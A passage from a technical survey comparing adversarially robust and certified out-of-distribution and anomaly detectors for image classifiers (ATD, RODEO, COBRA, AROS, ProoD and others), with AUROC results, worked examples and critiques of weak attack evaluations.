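Some earlier defences did better than guessing when the attack altered only one side, but all of them fell below 50% AUROC when it altered both. ATD's result also held up against AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in turn and keeps the most damaging result. Its AUROC with both sides altered was 68.8%. When perturbations were limited to 4/255, PGD reduced ATD's AUROC only to 88.3%.

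ATD depends most on its robust features. When the attack altered both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs, ATD's AUROC fell to 2.9% with features from an ordinary classifier, compared with 51.1% with robust features but no attack on the discriminator during training.

ATD's results also varied widely around the average. When both familiar and unfamiliar images were altered, its AUROC was 93.7% on flowers and 90.2% on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-100 photographs, which look most like its training images and are the kind a person would most want it to flag, its AUROC was only 38.0%, which is worse than guessing.

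### Outliers close to the normal data

One possible reason for the weakness on similar images is that photographs of food look little like CIFAR-10 classes. In *RODEO*, Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2024) trained ATD and ALOE with different outliers and tested them on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. Both detectors did much worse under attack when trained with house numbers, handwritten digits or noise instead of photographs from TinyImageNet, a varied collection of small pictures.

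They explained this with a simple model. Suppose normal images lie around 0 on a line and the test outliers lie around 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the training outliers also lie around 4, the best boundary is at 2. An attacker who can move an image by 0.5 then gets 6.7% of the test outliers past the detector. If the training outliers lie around 8, the boundary moves to 4, and 69.1% get past. False alarms almost disappear, but the total error is much higher.

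The outliers must also be varied. If they all lie on one side of the normal data, the detector learns a boundary on that side and accepts everything on the other. With outliers in every direction, it learns a boundary that encloses the normal data.

RODEO makes such outliers from the normal images themselves:

1. Find words close in meaning to the normal label, such as "nail" for "screw", and add descriptions of defects, such as "broken screw".
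2. Partly cover a normal image with noise.
3. Remove the noise with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise in steps. At each step, use CLIP's gradient to push the picture towards one of the new labels.
4. Discard the picture if CLIP finds it too similar to the normal label.

A classifier then learns to put the generated images in an extra class, with PGD altering all the training images. The researchers tested it on one-class CIFAR-10, which treats one class as normal and the other nine as anomalous, and averaged the results over the ten choices of normal class. AUROC was 87.4% without an attack. When both normal and anomalous test images were altered by up to 8/255, it was 70.2% under 1,000 steps of PGD and 69.3% under AutoAttack.

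On CIFAR-10, using ordinary ImageNet photographs as outliers worked almost as well as using generated pictures (69.3% under PGD), so the good result there did not depend on generation. Gaussian noise gave only 15.2%. Generation helped much more on images that look nothing like ImageNet. On CT scans of the head, with a budget of 2/255, AUROC under attack was 68.6% with generated outliers and 1.3% with ImageNet photographs.

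But RODEO failed on MVTec, a standard test of industrial inspection with 15 kinds of objects and materials, such as bottles, screws and carpet. Its AUROC was 61.5% without an attack and 14.9% under an attack of size 2/255. Defects in these photographs can be small, and the generator may not draw realistic ones from a description such as "broken screw".

### Distorted copies for industrial inspection

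*Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues, 2025) introduced COBRA, which makes its outliers without an image generator. It distorts each normal photograph in at least two ways, for example by rotating it, blurring it heavily or pasting part of it elsewhere. A separate model then estimates how typical the distorted image is of the normal data. If the distorted image is more typical than the least typical 5% of normal training images, COBRA distorts the photograph again.

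The detector learns by contrastive training, which usually makes the features of two lightly edited copies of an image similar and pushes the features of different images apart. For inspection, this has an unwanted effect. Two photographs of intact bottles count as different images, so training separates them even though both are normal. COBRA gives extra weight to the pair that should be far apart, a photograph and its own distorted copy. It minimizes

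−log [(exp(s₁/t) − exp(s₂/t)) / (sum of exp(s/t) over all the image's pairs)]

where s₁ is the similarity between two light edits of the photograph, s₂ is its similarity to the distorted copy, and t is a constant. With t at 0.5, s₁ at 0.9 and s₂ at 0.5, the top of the fraction is 6.05 − 2.72 = 3.33. If s₂ falls to 0, it rises to 5.05. The sum at the bottom still pushes intact bottles apart, so the new term counteracts the problem rather than removing it.

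COBRA scores a new image by its similarity to the closest normal training image. On MVTec, its AUROC was 89.1% without an attack and 75.1% when 1,000 steps of PGD altered both normal and anomalous test images by up to 2/255. Ordinary contrastive training on the same distorted copies gave 76.4% and 58.7%. Part of COBRA's improvement came from an additional classifier that learns to tell normal photographs from distorted ones. Without it, the figures were 83.7% and 68.2%.

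The distortions work better for inspection than for other tasks. In tests that treated each class of ImageNet photographs in turn as normal, replacing the distorted copies with pictures from the image generator Dream-OOD raised AUROC under attack from 57.0% to 64.1%. In the RODEO results, too, the best source of outliers depended on the data.

### Robust features without new training

*Killing It with Zero-Shot* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2025) introduces ZARND, which also uses robust features but doesn't train on any outliers. ZARND removes the last layer of a ResNet-18 already trained adversarially on ImageNet and does no further training. It stores the features of the normal images, adds up the distances from a new image's features to the nearest stored ones, and gives the image a low detector score if the total is large.

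On one-class CIFAR-10, ZARND's AUROC fell from 89.7% without an attack to 62.4% when 100 steps of PGD altered both normal and novel test images by up to 4/255. With an ordinary ImageNet network, it fell from 93.9% to 0.0%. Adversarial training limits how far a small change in the pixels can move an image's features, and so how far an attacker can move the image towards or away from its neighbours in feature space. On MVTec, however, ZARND reached only 71.6% without an attack and 30.1% at 2/255. Features that distinguish a dog from a truck may contain too little information about a scratch, and adversarial training may remove some of the fine detail needed to detect one.

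### Features that settle at a stable point

The AROS detector uses a dynamical system to cancel the effect of an attack. Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, first trained a classifier adversarially on the familiar images. They fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each class and sampled from its unlikely outskirts to get artificial OOD features, so AROS needs no outlier images. The features then become the starting point z of a system that changes over time according to

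dz/dt = h(z)

where h is a small neural network. A point where h(z) = 0 is an equilibrium, because the system stays there. It is asymptotically stable in Lyapunov's sense if a system that starts close enough to it stays close and eventually returns. AROS trains h so that familiar and OOD features settle at different stable equilibria, and a final layer, designed to keep these equilibria far apart, decides between them.

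A one-dimensional example is dz/dt = z − z³, which has stable equilibria at 1 and −1. Suppose familiar inputs should end at 1 and OOD inputs at −1. A familiar input that starts at 0.9 moves to 1. It still does if an attacker shifts its start to 0.6, so the attack has no lasting effect. But if a familiar input starts at 0.2 and the attacker shifts it to −0.1, it moves to −1, so a small change reverses the result.

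Stability therefore protects inputs that start well inside the right region, but the theorem does not give the size of that region. Mirzaei and Mathis encourage stability with a training loss based on a sufficient condition for it. Near an equilibrium, a matrix of slopes approximates h. Small disturbances die out if each diagonal entry is negative and larger in absolute value than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. This condition applies to features near an equilibrium and does not guarantee an AUROC for all images within a pixel budget.

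When 1,000-step PGD attacked both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs, AROS had an AUROC of 80.1% on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, and 67.0% with the datasets swapped. The best earlier detectors in the comparison had 37.8% and 29.0%. The 37.8% is almost the same as ATD's 38.0% at 8/255, which suggests that the perturbation budget was the same. A system like AROS that pulls nearby starting points together also shrinks the gradients that PGD follows, so Mirzaei and Mathis had good reason to test it with AutoAttack too, which includes one gradient-free attack among its four.

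### Defending an inspector that has seen four photographs

The detector that Khan and Krawczyk attacked compares images with only a few photographs of intact products, too few to train a network adversarially. Their defence leaves the detector's image model, DINOv2, unchanged and adds two steps. DINOv2 divides an image into squares of 14 × 14 pixels, and an attack's changes are fitted to that grid. One step therefore scores eight copies of the image, seven of them shifted at random by up to seven pixels in each direction, and takes the median score for each part of the image. The other corrects the image's features with a small network, trained on the same photographs to turn the features of noisy or attacked copies back into those of the originals.

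The table gives AUROC at 8/255 with four photographs of intact products. VisA and MPDD are two other collections of inspection photographs. The first attack on the defended detector did not account for the defence, while the adaptive one computed gradients through both steps and averaged them over ten random shifts.

| Dataset | No defence, no attack | No defence, attack | Defence, same attack | Defence, adaptive attack |
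|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec | 97.5% | 25.8% | 76.2% | 67.1% |
| VisA | 91.2% | 24.9% | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| MPDD | 78.7% | 32.1% | 59.4% | 55.4% |

The defence lowered AUROC on unaltered images by at most 2.4 points. The adaptive attack removed about a fifth of the improvement on MVTec, but on VisA it did slightly less damage than the attack that did not account for the defence. An attacker who knows more should be able to do at least as well, so the adaptive attack was probably not the best one available. Khan and Krawczyk concluded from it that misleading gradients were not the source of the robustness, but the VisA result does not support so strong a conclusion.

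### Signs of a weak attack

Several other results suggest that the attack failed to find the most damaging changes. On photographs of carpet, COBRA's AUROC was 60.7% without an attack and 84.9% with one. An attacker can always leave the images alone, so the worst-case AUROC cannot be above 60.7%. Using 60.7% for this category lowers COBRA's average under attack on MVTec from 75.1% to 73.5%. AUROC also rose under attack on one-class MNIST, from 92.8% to 96.4%. COBRA's score depends only on the closest training image, which may give PGD the same unreliable gradients as other nearest-neighbour detectors do.

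ZARND also scored lower under a stronger attack. The original test used 100 steps from one random starting point. For the COBRA paper, Mirzaei and colleagues used 1,000 steps from ten starting points, with the same limit on perturbation size. ZARND's AUROC fell from 62.4% to 56.0% on one-class CIFAR-10 and from 62.9% to 47.6% on one-class CIFAR-100.

The doubts are greatest about SaGD, a geometric defence described in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*. It maps features onto two curved spaces, a sphere and a hyperbolic space, where images of the same class should cluster tightly. During training it alters the familiar images with an attack called Jitter. It also looks for network weights at which the loss stays low when the weights change slightly, because adversarial training tends to produce sharp, unstable minima. The detector scores an image by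 its distance to a nearby training example and needs no outliers.

On CIFAR-10, SaGD's AUROC was 95.8% without an attack and 94.7% under PGD at 8/255, far better than ATD's 69.3%. But the attacks came from a standard toolbox for attacking classifiers, and the paper does not describe adapting them to the detector score. In the same test, ATOM kept an AUROC of 72.6% under PGD, although Azizmalayeri and colleagues had reduced it to 6.7% by attacking its score directly. The different OOD images used in the two tests are unlikely to explain such a large gap. On CIFAR-100, SaGD did slightly better under attack than without one (88.1% versus 87.3%). These results show that SaGD resists attacks on its classifier, but not how well it would resist an attack on its score.

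Azizmalayeri and colleagues had already found that OSAD, an earlier defence, had an AUROC of 81.3% under an attack on the classifier but 54.4% under an attack on its detector score.

### The results side by side

The next table leaves out SaGD because of this doubt. Each attack gives only an upper estimate of the worst-case AUROC, so the table shows the lowest AUROC from any published test with the stated budget. In the multi-class tasks, all CIFAR-10 classes are familiar. ZARND and COBRA do not use the class labels.

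| Task | Detector | Budget | Inputs altered | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-class, CIFAR-10 against several datasets | ATD | 8/255 | OOD only | 94.3% | 86.1% |
| Multi-class, CIFAR-10 against several datasets | ATD | 8/255 | Both | 94.3% | 68.8% |
| Multi-class, CIFAR-10 against several datasets | RODEO | 8/255 | Both | 93.2% | 68.8% |
| Multi-class, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | ATD | 8/255 | OOD only | 82.0% | 64.1% |
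| Multi-class, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | ATD | 8/255 | Both | 82.0% | 38.0% |
| Multi-class, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | AROS | 8/255 (inferred) | Both | – | 80.1% |
| Multi-class, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | COBRA | 4/255 | Both | 76.0% | 63.3% |
| Multi-class, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | ZARND | 4/255 | Both | 76.6% | 34.1% |
| One-class, CIFAR-10 | RODEO | 8/255 | Both | 87.4% | 69.3% |
| One-class, CIFAR-10 | COBRA | 4/255 | Both | 83.7% | 60.7% |
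| One-class, CIFAR-10 | ZARND | 4/255 | Both | 89.7% | 56.0% |
| One-class, MVTec | COBRA | 2/255 | Both | 89.1% | 74.8% |
| One-class, MVTec | ZARND | 2/255 | Both | 71.6% | 28.8% |
| One-class, MVTec | RODEO | 2/255 | Both | 61.5% | 13.4% |
| One-class, MVTec, four photographs | Khan and Krawczyk | 8/255 | Both | 97.7% | 67.1% |

No detector in the table was best on every task. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, RODEO did no better than ATD when results were averaged over several datasets, but on CIFAR-100 its AUROC under PGD was 64.7%, compared with 54.8% for ATD. On one-class CIFAR-10, RODEO kept a higher AUROC than COBRA against perturbations twice as large, but COBRA was far ahead on MVTec.

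The most surprising result is AROS's AUROC under attack on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, which is almost as high as ATD's without an attack. This result most needs testing by another team, using an attack designed for AROS's dynamical system.

Most of the comparisons between these detectors come from overlapping teams. Hossein Mirzaei is the first author of the papers on RODEO, COBRA, ZARND and AROS, and several of ATD's authors also worked on RODEO. Khan and Krawczyk, who are outside these teams, compared their own defence with COBRA and reported rerunning COBRA under a 20-step PGD attack. But their COBRA figures are identical to the published ones, which came from a 1,000-step attack, so they add little independent evidence.

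Khan and Krawczyk also included PatchGuard, a detector trained under attack on the full set of normal photographs. At 8/255, its AUROC on MVTec was 68.3%, compared with 76.2% for their own method. That attack ignored their defence, however, and the adaptive attack reduced their result to 67.1%, below PatchGuard's. On VisA and MPDD, PatchGuard was ahead by 14.0 and 11.2 points even without the adaptive attack.

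AUROC can also make a detector look safer than it is in use. In the SaGD paper's test, ATD had an AUROC of 79.6% under PGD, but its FPR95 was 57.0%. A system that sent flagged images to a person would have let more than half of the OOD images through, even though the attack was probably weak.

### The price on unaltered images

Most of these defences also make a detector less accurate when nobody is attacking it. COBRA's average AUROC over ten datasets was 84.1% on unaltered images, and training it without the attack raised this to 90.7%. On MVTec, COBRA scored 89.1%, while the best undefended detector in the comparison scored 99.5%. A factory that expects no attacks would miss more damaged products, or wrongly flag more intact ones, if it used COBRA instead of that detector.

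Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, found a similar drawback in a much broader test without attacks. They ran 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet in different ways. Among the versions less accurate than the standard one, most of which had been adversarially trained, OOD detection tended to get worse as accuracy fell (a rank correlation of 0.38).

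The decline was steep for softmax confidence and GEN, but modest for nearest-neighbour distances. Confidence-based detectors rely on the gaps between logits, which adversarial training narrows. ZARND uses distances instead, which may be why it lost only 4.2 points on unaltered CIFAR-10 images when robust features replaced ordinary ones.

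## Proven limits on confidence around unfamiliar inputs

An AUROC measured under attack can drop when someone finds a better attack, as happened with ZARND, ATOM and ACET. A proof can rule out such drops.

An attack may miss the image with the highest detector score among those within the budget around an OOD photograph. A proof, which researchers call a certificate, gives an upper bound on the detector score of every image in that set.

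The guaranteed AUROC is the chance that a random in-distribution input scores above the ceiling of a random OOD input. In the earlier example, the five in-distribution scores were 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70. An attack might raise the five OOD scores to 0.98, 0.92, 0.80, 0.65 and 0.55, with ceilings of 0.995, 0.96, 0.92, 0.75 and 0.60. The in-distribution score is higher in 18 of the 25 comparisons with the attacked scores, but in only 14 of the 25 with the ceilings. The AUROC under attack is thus 72% and the guaranteed AUROC is 56%, and the true worst case lies between them. An ordinary network has no ceiling below 100% confidence, so its guaranteed AUROC is 0%.

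### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a ceiling by replacing every number in a network with a range. As an example, take a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and one output:

a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

b = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)

score = 2a − b

For the input x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, a is 0.2, b is 0.5 and the score is −0.1. With a budget of 0.1, IBP finds the ceiling as follows:

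1. The first input can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7, and the second from 0.3 to 0.5.
2. The unit a is largest when x₁ is as high and x₂ as low as possible, which gives 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. At its smallest, it is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.
3. The unit b lies between 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.3 and 0.7 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.7.
4. The score is largest when a is at its top and b at its bottom, so the ceiling is 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5.

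The same rule applies to a large network. To find the top of a range, IBP multiplies each positive weight by the top of its input's range and each negative weight by the bottom. ReLU never falls when its input rises, so applying it to both ends gives a valid new range. Finding all the ranges takes about twice as much computation as running the network normally.

The true maximum in this example is 0.3, when x₁ is 0.7 and x₂ is 0.3. IBP gives 0.5 because it treats a and b as independent. It sets x₁ to 0.7 to make a large and to 0.5 to make b small, but x₁ cannot have both values at once. This overestimate tends to grow from layer to layer, and the ceilings for an ordinary deep network are too high to be useful. However, a ceiling depends on the network's weights, so engineers can train the network to lower it.

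### Density estimates that guarantee low confidence far away

The first guarantees of low confidence around OOD inputs did not use IBP. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, combined a classifier with two density estimates, one for familiar images and one for a broad collection of other pictures. Their method is called certified certain uncertainty (CCU). If r is the familiar density divided by the other density, and both kinds of image are equally common, the confidence with K classes is at most

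(r + 1/K) / (r + 1)

This holds even if the classifier itself is 100% confident. Where r is close to zero, every class gets a probability of about 1/K.

Each density is a sum of 100 bell-shaped curves. Meinke and Hein force the curves for the other pictures to be wider, so that they fade more slowly with distance. In a one-dimensional example with ten classes, each density is a single curve centred at 0, with a standard deviation of 1 for familiar images and 2 for the others. At the centre, r, the density for familiar images divided by the density for the others, is 2, and the confidence can reach 70%. At a distance of 3, r is 0.068 and the limit is 15.8%. At a distance of 5, the limit is almost exactly 10%. The proven limit therefore rules out the overconfidence of ReLU networks far from their training data, and it can be used to calculate the distance at which the confidence must be low.

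It also limits confidence across a whole neighbourhood. For all points within 1 of the point at distance 5, the familiar density is at most its value at distance 4, and the other density is at least its value at distance 6. These two values give a confidence ceiling of 15.1%.

To test this, Meinke and Hein took 200 images of random noise and computed the largest neighbourhood of each in which CCU's confidence was guaranteed not to exceed 1.1/K, or 11% on CIFAR-10. They then searched these neighbourhoods for high-confidence images, using 500 steps of PGD from 50 starting points. On CIFAR-10, standard training and outlier exposure both had an AUROC of 0.0%, ACET had 99.9% and CCU had 100%. CCU's perfect result follows from how they chose the neighbourhoods, so the test mainly shows how badly most other methods fail close to images that should be trivial to reject.

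CCU's guarantees do not carry over to limits on how much each pixel can change. They use a distance that adds up changes over the whole image, so changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by 0.01 moves it a Euclidean distance of 0.01 × √3,072, or 0.55. CCU's own distance can be larger still, because it gives extra weight to directions in which photographs vary little. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) converted the guarantees to per-pixel limits. Even for random noise, the resulting upper bounds on confidence were above the highest confidence on any real test image. CCU's density estimates are also too simple to tell one kind of photograph from another, so it guarantees little about OOD photographs.

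### Training on the interval bounds

Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore trained a network directly on IBP ceilings. Their method, GOOD (guaranteed out-of-distribution detection), computes a ceiling on the difference between every pair of logits for each outlier. Suppose a classifier has three classes, and the first logit can exceed the second by at most 1 and the third by at most 0.5. The first class's probability is then at most 1 / (1 + e⁻¹ + e⁻⁰·⁵), or 50.6%. Repeating this for each class and taking the highest result gives a ceiling on the confidence.

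At the start of training, these ceilings are so high that they would outweigh everything else the network has to learn. GOOD therefore uses the logarithm of the ceiling and raises the budget gradually from near zero. In one example, the trained network's confidence was guaranteed to stay below 22.7% for every image within 0.01 of a photograph of a chimpanzee.

The outliers came from a web collection that included pictures of CIFAR-10 classes, so forcing low confidence around them also lowered confidence on real CIFAR-10 images. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, the full method had an AUROC of 70.0% without an attack and a guaranteed AUROC of 54.2%. Bitterwolf and colleagues also tested a milder version that applies the confidence ceilings only to the 80% of outliers in each batch that are easiest to reject. Its AUROC without an attack was higher, at 85.6%, but its guaranteed AUROC was lower,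 at 42.3%.

Both versions were 90.1% accurate on CIFAR-10. An ordinary network of the same design had the same accuracy, so training on the ceilings did not itself reduce accuracy. A standard ResNet-18 is about 95% accurate, and the two versions fell short of that because their design had to be shallow to keep the ceilings low. Meinke and colleagues later tried the same code on CIFAR-100 and got networks with less than 25% accuracy.

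The guarantees were much stronger when the familiar images were easy to tell apart from everything else. A house-number classifier with an accuracy of 96.3% had a guaranteed AUROC of 98.1% against CIFAR-10 photographs at a budget of 0.03. For a handwritten-digit classifier at a budget of 0.3, the guaranteed AUROC was 99.4% against greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs but only 3.3% against handwritten letters. Without an attack, the digit classifier had an AUROC of 99.0% on the letters, although it had never seen any in training. An attack reduced this to 53.8%, so the true worst case is somewhere between 3.3% and 53.8%.

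### A certified discriminator beside an ordinary classifier

Meinke and colleagues avoided GOOD's loss of accuracy by giving classification and certification to different networks. ProoD has an ordinary classifier, such as a ResNet-18, and a small discriminator that estimates the probability d that an image is familiar. If the classifier gives class y the probability c, the combined probability is

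d × c + (1 − d) / K

The combined prediction equals the classifier's when d is 1 and gives every class a probability of 1/K when d is 0. The combination never changes which class ranks first, so accuracy stays the same.

An attacker may be able to raise c to 100%, but no further. The confidence within the budget is therefore at most

(K − 1)/K × (highest d) + 1/K

Only the discriminator needs a certificate. Suppose IBP shows that d cannot exceed 30% for any allowed alteration of a house number image. With ten classes, the confidence is then at most 0.9 × 30% + 10% = 37%, however the attack affects the classifier. The classifier can have any design, because the formula relies only on its probabilities not exceeding 100%.

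The discriminator has only five layers with weights, which helps keep the upper bounds on its score low. Training raises its score on familiar images and lowers the IBP upper bound around outliers. Training does not alter the familiar images, so ProoD does not protect against an attacker who modifies them to cause false alarms.

Training gives familiar images and outliers equal weight, so the discriminator tends to assign both a low probability of being familiar. To offset this, Meinke and colleagues added a constant to the discriminator's logit before they trained the classifier. For CIFAR-10 the constant was 3, which suits a system that receives about 20 familiar images for every OOD one. The change improves results on unaltered images but weakens the guarantee. For example, an upper bound of 30% on the discriminator's probability becomes 90%, which raises the bound on the classifier's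 confidence from 37% to 91%.

ProoD also avoids overconfidence far from the data. The discriminator's last hidden units are ReLUs, so their outputs are never negative, and training keeps all the weights on those outputs below zero. If every input value is multiplied by a growing factor α, each output eventually follows a straight line. The line cannot slope downwards, because the output would then fall below zero. Suppose there are two units with outputs 0.5α and 0.2α + 1, weights of −1 and −2, and a constant of 3. The discriminator's logit is

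3 − 0.5α − 2 × (0.2α + 1) = 1 − 0.9α

At α = 1, d is 52% and the ceiling on confidence with ten classes is 57%. At α = 10, d is 0.03% and the ceiling is 10.03%. The argument fails only if no output grows along the ray. Meinke and colleagues used gradient ascent to look for directions in which d stays high, but d fell towards zero in all 100 they found.

### What ProoD guarantees

The table gives AUROC with a budget of 0.01. Restricted ImageNet contains ImageNet photographs of nine types of animals. The last column is for the discriminator alone, without the added constant or the classifier.

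| Familiar data | OOD images | Standard network, under attack | ProoD, no attack | ProoD, guaranteed | Discriminator alone, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.7% | 89.8% | 46.1% | 57.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.3% | 98.3% | 53.3% | 65.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Classrooms | 0.5% | 100.0% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smooth noise | 0.7% | 99.9% | 38.2% | 49.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.4% | 76.6% | 17.3% | 52.1% |
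| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.2% | 91.5% | 19.7% | 58.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Classrooms | 0.3% | 100.0% | 22.5% | 66.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Smooth noise | 0.4% | 98.9% | 9.0% | 26.4% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Flowers | 0.5% | 96.9% | 57.5% | 76.8% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Aircraft | 0.0% | 99.8% | 67.4% | 89.3% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Cars | 0.1% | 99.9% | 65.7% | 86.9% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Smooth noise | 8.6% | 98.6% | 52.7% | 74.0% |

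ProoD's accuracy was 94.99% on CIFAR-10, 77.16% on CIFAR-100 and 97.25% on Restricted ImageNet. Standard networks had 95.01%, 77.38% and 96.34%, so ProoD provided its guarantees with almost no loss of accuracy.

ProoD combines good detection on unaltered images, where its AUROC is 98.3%, with a limit on how far an attack can lower it. Under attack, its AUROC is guaranteed to be at least 53.3%. That is only slightly better than a detector that gave each image a random score, which would have an AUROC of 50% with or without an attack, but ProoD is far better on unaltered images. A standard network also does well on unaltered images, but an attack reduces its AUROC to 0.3%.

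The guarantees are still low, with six of the 12 below 50%, including all those for CIFAR-100. The discriminator alone does better on CIFAR-100, so much of the weakness comes from combining it with the classifier. One likely reason is the added constant, which was 5 for CIFAR-100 and so raised the ceilings further. Another is that a classifier with 100 classes is less confident about real photographs, so its confidence in them is less likely to exceed the ceilings.

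Stronger proof techniques would barely improve ProoD's guarantees, because actual attacks already brought its AUROC close to them on all these tests. Meinke and colleagues also tried ten discriminators of different sizes and found no link between size and guarantee. Retraining the classifier did help, raising the guarantee for aircraft to 67.4%, compared with 59.7% when they attached the discriminator to a finished classifier. The version without retraining may still suit an operator who cannot retrain a system already in use.

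### The guarantee at a fixed threshold

ProoD guarantees almost nothing at the usual threshold, which accepts 95% of familiar images. Its guaranteed FPR95 was between 99.9% and 100% on every test in the table. Actual attacks got at least 98.7% of the altered images accepted, so the weakness is real and not just the result of a loose bound. The threshold has to be low enough to accept quite unusual familiar images, and an attack can raise the model's confidence above that level on nearly every OOD image. The discriminator alone had a guaranteed FPR95 of 64% to 68% on flowers, aircraft and cars, but it cannot classify images. Meinke and colleagues concluded that no current method could give useful bounds on this measure.

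GOOD's house-number classifier is an exception, as its guaranteed AUROC shows. At the usual threshold, 5% of familiar images score too low to be accepted, and any OOD image whose ceiling reaches the threshold ranks above all of them. If a share f of OOD images can reach it, at least 5% × f of all pairs of one familiar and one OOD image are in the wrong order. A guaranteed AUROC of 98.1% means that at most 1.9% of pairs are in the wrong order, so f cannot exceed 38%. A guarantee this strong may be possible only when the familiar images are as distinctive as house numbers.

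### Denoising and randomized smoothing

Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023) added a denoiser to ProoD in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*. Their detector, DISTRO, adds random noise to each image and removes it with one step of a diffusion model before passing the image to the classifier. This can also remove an attacker's changes. The discriminator still receives the original image.

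The denoiser improved the results under attack, although it provides no proof. On CIFAR-10, DISTRO's AUROC under attack, averaged over several OOD datasets, was 83.24%, compared with 64.22% for ProoD. When an attack altered familiar images by up to 2/255, DISTRO classified 73.3% of them correctly and ProoD classified 2.7%. Franco and colleagues acknowledged that some of this gain may disappear under a better attack, because random noise makes the gradients less reliable.

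DISTRO's guarantee for pixel budgets comes from ProoD's discriminator, so it did not improve on ProoD's. At a budget of 0.01, the average guaranteed AUROC was 59.53% for DISTRO and 59.56% for ProoD. Franco and colleagues also computed an average guaranteed FPR95, which was 100% for both and 72.45% for a GOOD network, partly on random noise.

They used randomized smoothing for another kind of bound. It replaces a network's output with the average output over many noisy copies of the image. A small change to the image hardly changes this average, because the two sets of noisy copies largely overlap. If the noise has standard deviation σ, an average probability can change by at most

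√(2/π) / σ × (total size of the change)

where the total size is the square root of the sum of squared changes. With σ at 0.12, as in their tests, a change of total size 0.05 can raise the average confidence by at most 0.33. But for the total size of 0.55 that a pixel budget of 0.01 permits, the formula allows an increase of 3.7, which says nothing about a number that cannot exceed 1.

This bound applies to the smoothed version of any classifier, not to the original classifier. The average over noisy copies of an image can't be computed exactly, so Franco and colleagues estimated it from 10,000 copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of error. They reported a guaranteed AUROC of 88.97% for DISTRO, which is not comparable with the 59.53%. The size of the allowed change varied from image to image. Images for which the method gave no certificate got a score of 0, so OOD images with no proven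 ceiling were counted as safely rejected. A true lower bound would have to count them as possible failures.

### Later certificates

A network can also be built with a limit on its rate of change. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Béthune, Novello and colleagues, 2023) uses networks whose score never changes by more than the total size of the change to the input. If an anomaly scores −0.8 and the attacker may make a change of total size 0.3, its score cannot exceed −0.5. The guaranteed AUROC therefore takes no more computing than an ordinary one and requires no random sampling.

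Their score estimates how far an input lies inside or outside the region of normal data. Training needs no collection of outliers. It starts from random noise, moves the noise towards the network's current boundary and trains the network to place it outside. As with smoothing, the guarantee covers only changes up to a certain total size, so it protects much less when an attacker can change every pixel.

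The same difference matters for a smoothed detector of damaged products in *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024). The detector had a certified AUROC of 98.2% on one set of industrial photographs, for changes of total size 0.2. A change of that size, spread evenly over a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, would alter each value by about 0.0005, or an eighth of a brightness level. Smoothing with more noise would allow a larger change, but it could also hide the defects.

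Work from 2025 and 2026 does not appear to have raised the guaranteed AUROC for pixel budgets on these image tests. *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025) reports an AUROC of about 86% on CIFAR-10 for budgets of 0.001 to 0.004, but this figure is measured rather than proven, and it is only 0.3 points above that of an ordinary nearest-neighbour detector. Stoica and colleagues describe the resistance of their 2026 smoothing-based detector as empirical. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks with a known limit on their rate of change, still lists certificates large enough to be useful as one of two requirements for a successful method.

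A certificate may limit false alarms without limiting missed OOD inputs. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves a limit on false alarms for a detector that keeps learning while in use. In a test, an attacker moved the features of each OOD input three quarters of the way towards a similar familiar example. False alarms stayed at about 5%, as the proof guarantees, but the share of OOD inputs the detector caught fell from 61.5% to 0.4%.

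### Fooling images outside the certified neighbourhoods

A guaranteed AUROC covers only the neighbourhoods of the test images. If each of an image's 3,072 values can change by up to 0.01 in either direction, one neighbourhood takes up at most 0.02^3,072, or about 10^−5,219, of the space of possible images. The neighbourhoods of a thousand test images together take up at most about 10^−5,216. Someone making a fooling image has no such limit on changes and can leave these neighbourhoods in the first few steps.

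The definition also fixes the starting images. Meinke and colleagues considered letting the attacker choose the worst OOD image, but rejected this measure because a single high-confidence image would bring its value close to zero. Fixing the images is sensible for comparing detectors, but it leaves out the attack that produces fooling images, in which the attacker needs only one image and can search anywhere for it.

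IBP can compute a ceiling on confidence around any image, including a fooling image that a system has just received. But the ceiling is never below the confidence at the image itself, so for a fooling image it would be high. A single calculation cannot usefully cover all images either. A budget of 0.5 around a plain grey image covers every possible image, including real photographs, so the ceiling would have to be at least as high as the confidence on those photographs.

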